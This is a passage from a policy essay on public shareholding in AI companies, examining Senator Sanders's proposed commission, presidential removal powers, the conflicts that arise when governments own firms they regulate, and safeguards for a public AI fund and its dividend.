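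Drago and Laine's argument also applies inside such companies. If AI systems did the engineering, staff could no longer do much to check the board or the chief executive by threatening to resign. The board might then find it easier to dismiss the chief executive, but a chief executive whom the systems obeyed would also find it easier to ignore the board.

Furendal thinks sharing the income would not address the most serious political problem. A company that can move its investment elsewhere can legally persuade a government to lower its taxes or relax its rules, even if it also pays everybody a dividend. Regulation can also fail, because the companies may be powerful enough to weaken it. Furendal therefore sees the danger to democracy as the best argument for collective ownership, which would give people chosen by the public a say in these companies' decisions. Furendal also warns that a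 small political elite could abuse collective ownership where the state isn't democratic.

### The commission in Sanders's bill

Senator Sanders's bill is meant to provide this kind of control. His office says a commission would use the public's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans and push for ones that help them. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any proposal but couldn't pass one alone. In practice it would usually win, because many small shareholders don't vote. If the holders of a fifth of the other shares didn't vote, the commission would have 56 per cent of the votes cast.

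At Anthropic, the founders' share of the votes would fall from 50.1 per cent to about 25 per cent. If the levy also covered the special share through which the company's independent trust elects directors, the trust would have to share that power with the commission. The bill would then weaken a body that exists to put safety ahead of profit, although the commission would have similar instructions.

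The bill before the U.S. Senate would direct the commission to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The commission would place as many directors on each company's board as its shares allowed. Those directors could pursue these goals even at the expense of profit, and nobody could sue them for it.

The bill includes several protections against abuse:

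- **Appointment.** The president chooses the seven commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate must confirm them. No more than four may belong to one party.
- **Tenure.** They serve for five years, and the president may remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.
- **Conflicts of interest.** They may not own AI shares. They can't have worked for an AI company in the two years before their appointment or take a job with one for five years afterwards.
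- **Openness.** The commission must publish how it voted at least every quarter.
- **Competition.** It may not use its votes to coordinate companies that compete with each other.

Under the appointment rules, a party that controlled both chambers and the presidency could still choose all seven appointees, because the Senate majority leader would write four of the lists and the Speaker of the House the other three. Three of the appointees would have to come from outside the party, but they wouldn't have to oppose it.

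The protection against removal may already have no force. Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court ruled that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, even though the law allowed removal only for the same three reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the ruling probably covers any commission that uses executive power, which includes carrying out a mandate from Congress against private parties. Sanders's commission might argue that it votes its shares as an investor and so doesn't use executive power, but that seems hard to win for a body inside the Treasury whose job is to make companies serve public goals.

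If the commission lost, whoever was president could control half the votes in every large American AI company. For example, if a company refused to build a system for tracking protesters, the president could ask the commission to replace the directors and dismiss any commissioner who objected. In August 2026 a court found that the Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. A government with half of Anthropic's votes might not need to retaliate, since it could try to change the management instead.

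Supporters reply that the companies already have this power and nobody elected them. Sanders describes the alternative as letting fewer than a dozen technology oligarchs decide how AI will change people's lives. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, argue that the debate over public shareholding is about whether people get a say in how a few companies remake work and public life. They point out that governments own part or all of Volkswagen, Renault and British Steel, and say such stakes have limited offshoring. These examples show that a democracy can own companies without becoming a dictatorship, but none of those companies makes something that could replace the police.

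The American Action Forum expects politics to corrupt the companies. Firms that want to sell to an AI company might care more about being on good terms with the White House than about making the best product. Directors the government didn't appoint might vote its way for fear of retaliation. Government representatives with identical instructions would sit on the boards of competing companies, so the companies might act alike even without coordinating. The AI industry would then have fewer independent decision-makers than it has now.

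In China, government investments in AI companies often carry a similar right to take part in decisions, according to Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). Voting shares increase the power of whoever governs, so how democratic the bill is depends on the president and Congress that run the commission. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) shares Sanders's diagnosis, naming the concentration of power among technology oligarchs as the most urgent risk from AI, but prefers another remedy to public shareholding.

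### Governments that own what they regulate

The US government has become a large shareholder without passing Sanders's bill. By October 2026 it had announced 43 deals involving shares or the right to buy them, worth around $30 billion, according to Mint. At least 16 were with companies in metals and other materials, 14 were in chips and nine in quantum computing. The stake in Intel peaked at $61 billion and fell to about $41 billion within weeks. Many officials make these deals, but nobody manages the whole portfolio.

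A government that owns shares in a company has a reason to use its other powers to raise their price. Sandler notes in *State Capitalism in America* that the departments acquiring stakes have promised to do so. This may be harmless when a department helps a mine get its permits, but it is more worrying when the company makes AI systems and the government is supposed to decide whether they are safe to release.

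Suppose a safety rule delays a new model and costs AI companies $100 billion in profit. The table shows who eventually bears the loss, if companies pay the full tax rate and pass on what remains to their shareholders.

| Arrangement | Loss to the government or public fund | Loss to other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate tax of 21%, no shares | $21 billion | $79 billion |
| The same tax, and 5% of the shares | $25 billion | $75 billion |
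| The same tax, and 50% of the shares | $60.5 billion | $39.5 billion |
| A profit tax of 60.5%, no shares | $60.5 billion | $39.5 billion |

A treasury that has to fund hospitals will object to the rule much more if it costs $60.5 billion than if it costs $21 billion. But the loss is just as large under a heavy profit tax as under public ownership. The conflict comes mainly from depending on AI profits, so governments can't avoid it by taxing the companies instead of owning them. By the same reasoning, a 5 per cent stake makes little difference, at least to the budget.

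Giving the government even a small stake could still win a company political favour. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raises the possibility that Altman's suggestion was meant to win over President Trump or obtain government contracts. At the June valuation, giving up 5 per cent of OpenAI would cost its owners $42.5 billion. That could be a good investment if it persuaded the government to drop a rule that would have cost them more.

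Voters would have a conflict of interest too. If a safety rule lowered the value of Sanders's $7 trillion fund by 10 per cent, the yearly payment would fall by about $103 a person, or $309 for the household in the example. Voters would notice the smaller cheque, but hardly any would notice an accident the rule prevented. If the dividend were a family's whole income, the pressure against such rules would be far greater.

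There is no direct evidence yet of how much this matters for AI, because the US government holds no shares in a leading AI developer. It also took a light approach to regulation before there was any talk of taking shares. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) observes that a financial interest in the companies' growth would fit Trump's existing policy. So if the government took stakes and then blocked a safety rule, it would be hard to tell whether the shares were the reason.

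A public owner can also be more willing than a private one to give up profit. Sanders's directors could delay a dangerous model without anyone suing them, and other shareholders would have half as much to lose. The fund's incentives also depend on what it owns. If an AI system shut down the power grid for a week, a fund that held only AI shares might barely suffer, while one that owned part of every business would lose heavily. A broad fund therefore has a financial reason to want safe AI, although it might still undervalue harms that don't affect profits, such as the loss of privacy.

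Wilkins and Tucker think critics overlook the civic benefits of public shareholding. If people can see that they own part of a company, they have a reason to ask what it is doing and a right to expect an answer. The Intel deal brought few of these benefits because the government negotiated it with almost no public debate. Furendal adds that a dividend from a public fund lets people see themselves as owners collecting their share rather than as dependants of the companies.

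Ownership would probably give people a reason to support oversight, but mainly oversight of the money. Alaskans reacted strongly when the governor vetoed half of their dividend in 2016. Owners have an interest in catching managers who steal from them or politicians who raid the fund, but they have mixed feelings about rules that make the company safer but reduce the dividend. For those rules, the public might do better to rely on a regulator whose budget doesn't depend on AI profits.

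### Protecting the fund and the dividend

In the country with the equal dividend, the office both directs the AI systems and controls the payments. The usual safeguards for public funds deal mainly with the payments.

Independent trustees would run the fund under a legal duty to the people it pays. Congress could try to protect them from dismissal at will, as Federal Reserve governors still are, but the Supreme Court based that exception on the Federal Reserve's distinct history, which a new AI fund would not have. The Congressional Research Service suggests other methods that may survive legal challenge, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission can act. If five of Sanders's seven commissioners had to agree, a party with four seats would need at least one vote from outside the party.

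A president could exploit these rules by dismissing three of the seven members and naming no replacements. The commission then couldn't vote its shares, and control would return to the founders and managers. Trustees chosen by the states or the citizens might be safer from the president, provided the courts didn't treat them as federal officials. Somebody would still have to oversee the trustees, because a handful of people would hold half the votes in the AI industry.

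Constitutional protection would make the payments harder to cut. Alaska's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend. An amendment to the US Constitution could protect both. Repealing it would take the agreement of 38 states, so any 13 could block the repeal. But passing the amendment would be just as hard, and it could also prevent sensible changes. For example, a payment fixed at 5 per cent of the fund each year might be more than the fund could afford.

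The most useful clause might require the same payment for everyone. The office could still halve the dividend, but it would have to halve it for its own supporters too, which makes the dividend a poor tool for punishing critics. Such a rule requires no extra spending, and the country could put it in an ordinary law while it waited for an amendment.

**Many separate funds** would prevent any single office from controlling the payments. Citizens might choose among fifty funds, much as Meade imagined competing investment trusts, and leave one that treated them badly. If a governor or a fraudster captured one fund, people in the other forty-nine would still receive their money. But the same legislature could tax or regulate all fifty at once. And if the funds owned half of an AI company between them, each would have 1 per cent of the votes. The managers would have much less to fear from them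 than from a single fund with 50 per cent, so splitting up the fund to protect people from the government would give some power back to the companies.

How the money reaches citizens may matter as much as who manages it. If AI companies pay the Treasury, and the Treasury pays citizens what it chooses, the government can fund itself without taxing citizens, like the oil states in Ross's study. If the companies pay dividends directly into accounts that citizens own, the government has to tax citizens to fund itself and persuade them to accept the tax. This tax would be easier to collect than a tax on wages because a computer could deduct it before anyone saw the money, so people might notice it less and demand less in return. But the government would at least need a court order or a new law to halve the balance in a household's account.

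None of these arrangements takes away the office's other power, which is to decide what the AI systems do. A family with a secure $90,000 a year could still have its messages read and its protests broken up by machines that it partly owned. Limiting this power requires the same checks that limit armies and police forces, such as courts that can stop an unlawful order and a legislature that can refuse the money. Requiring several independent bodies to approve any change to the instructions of the most powerful systems would also help.
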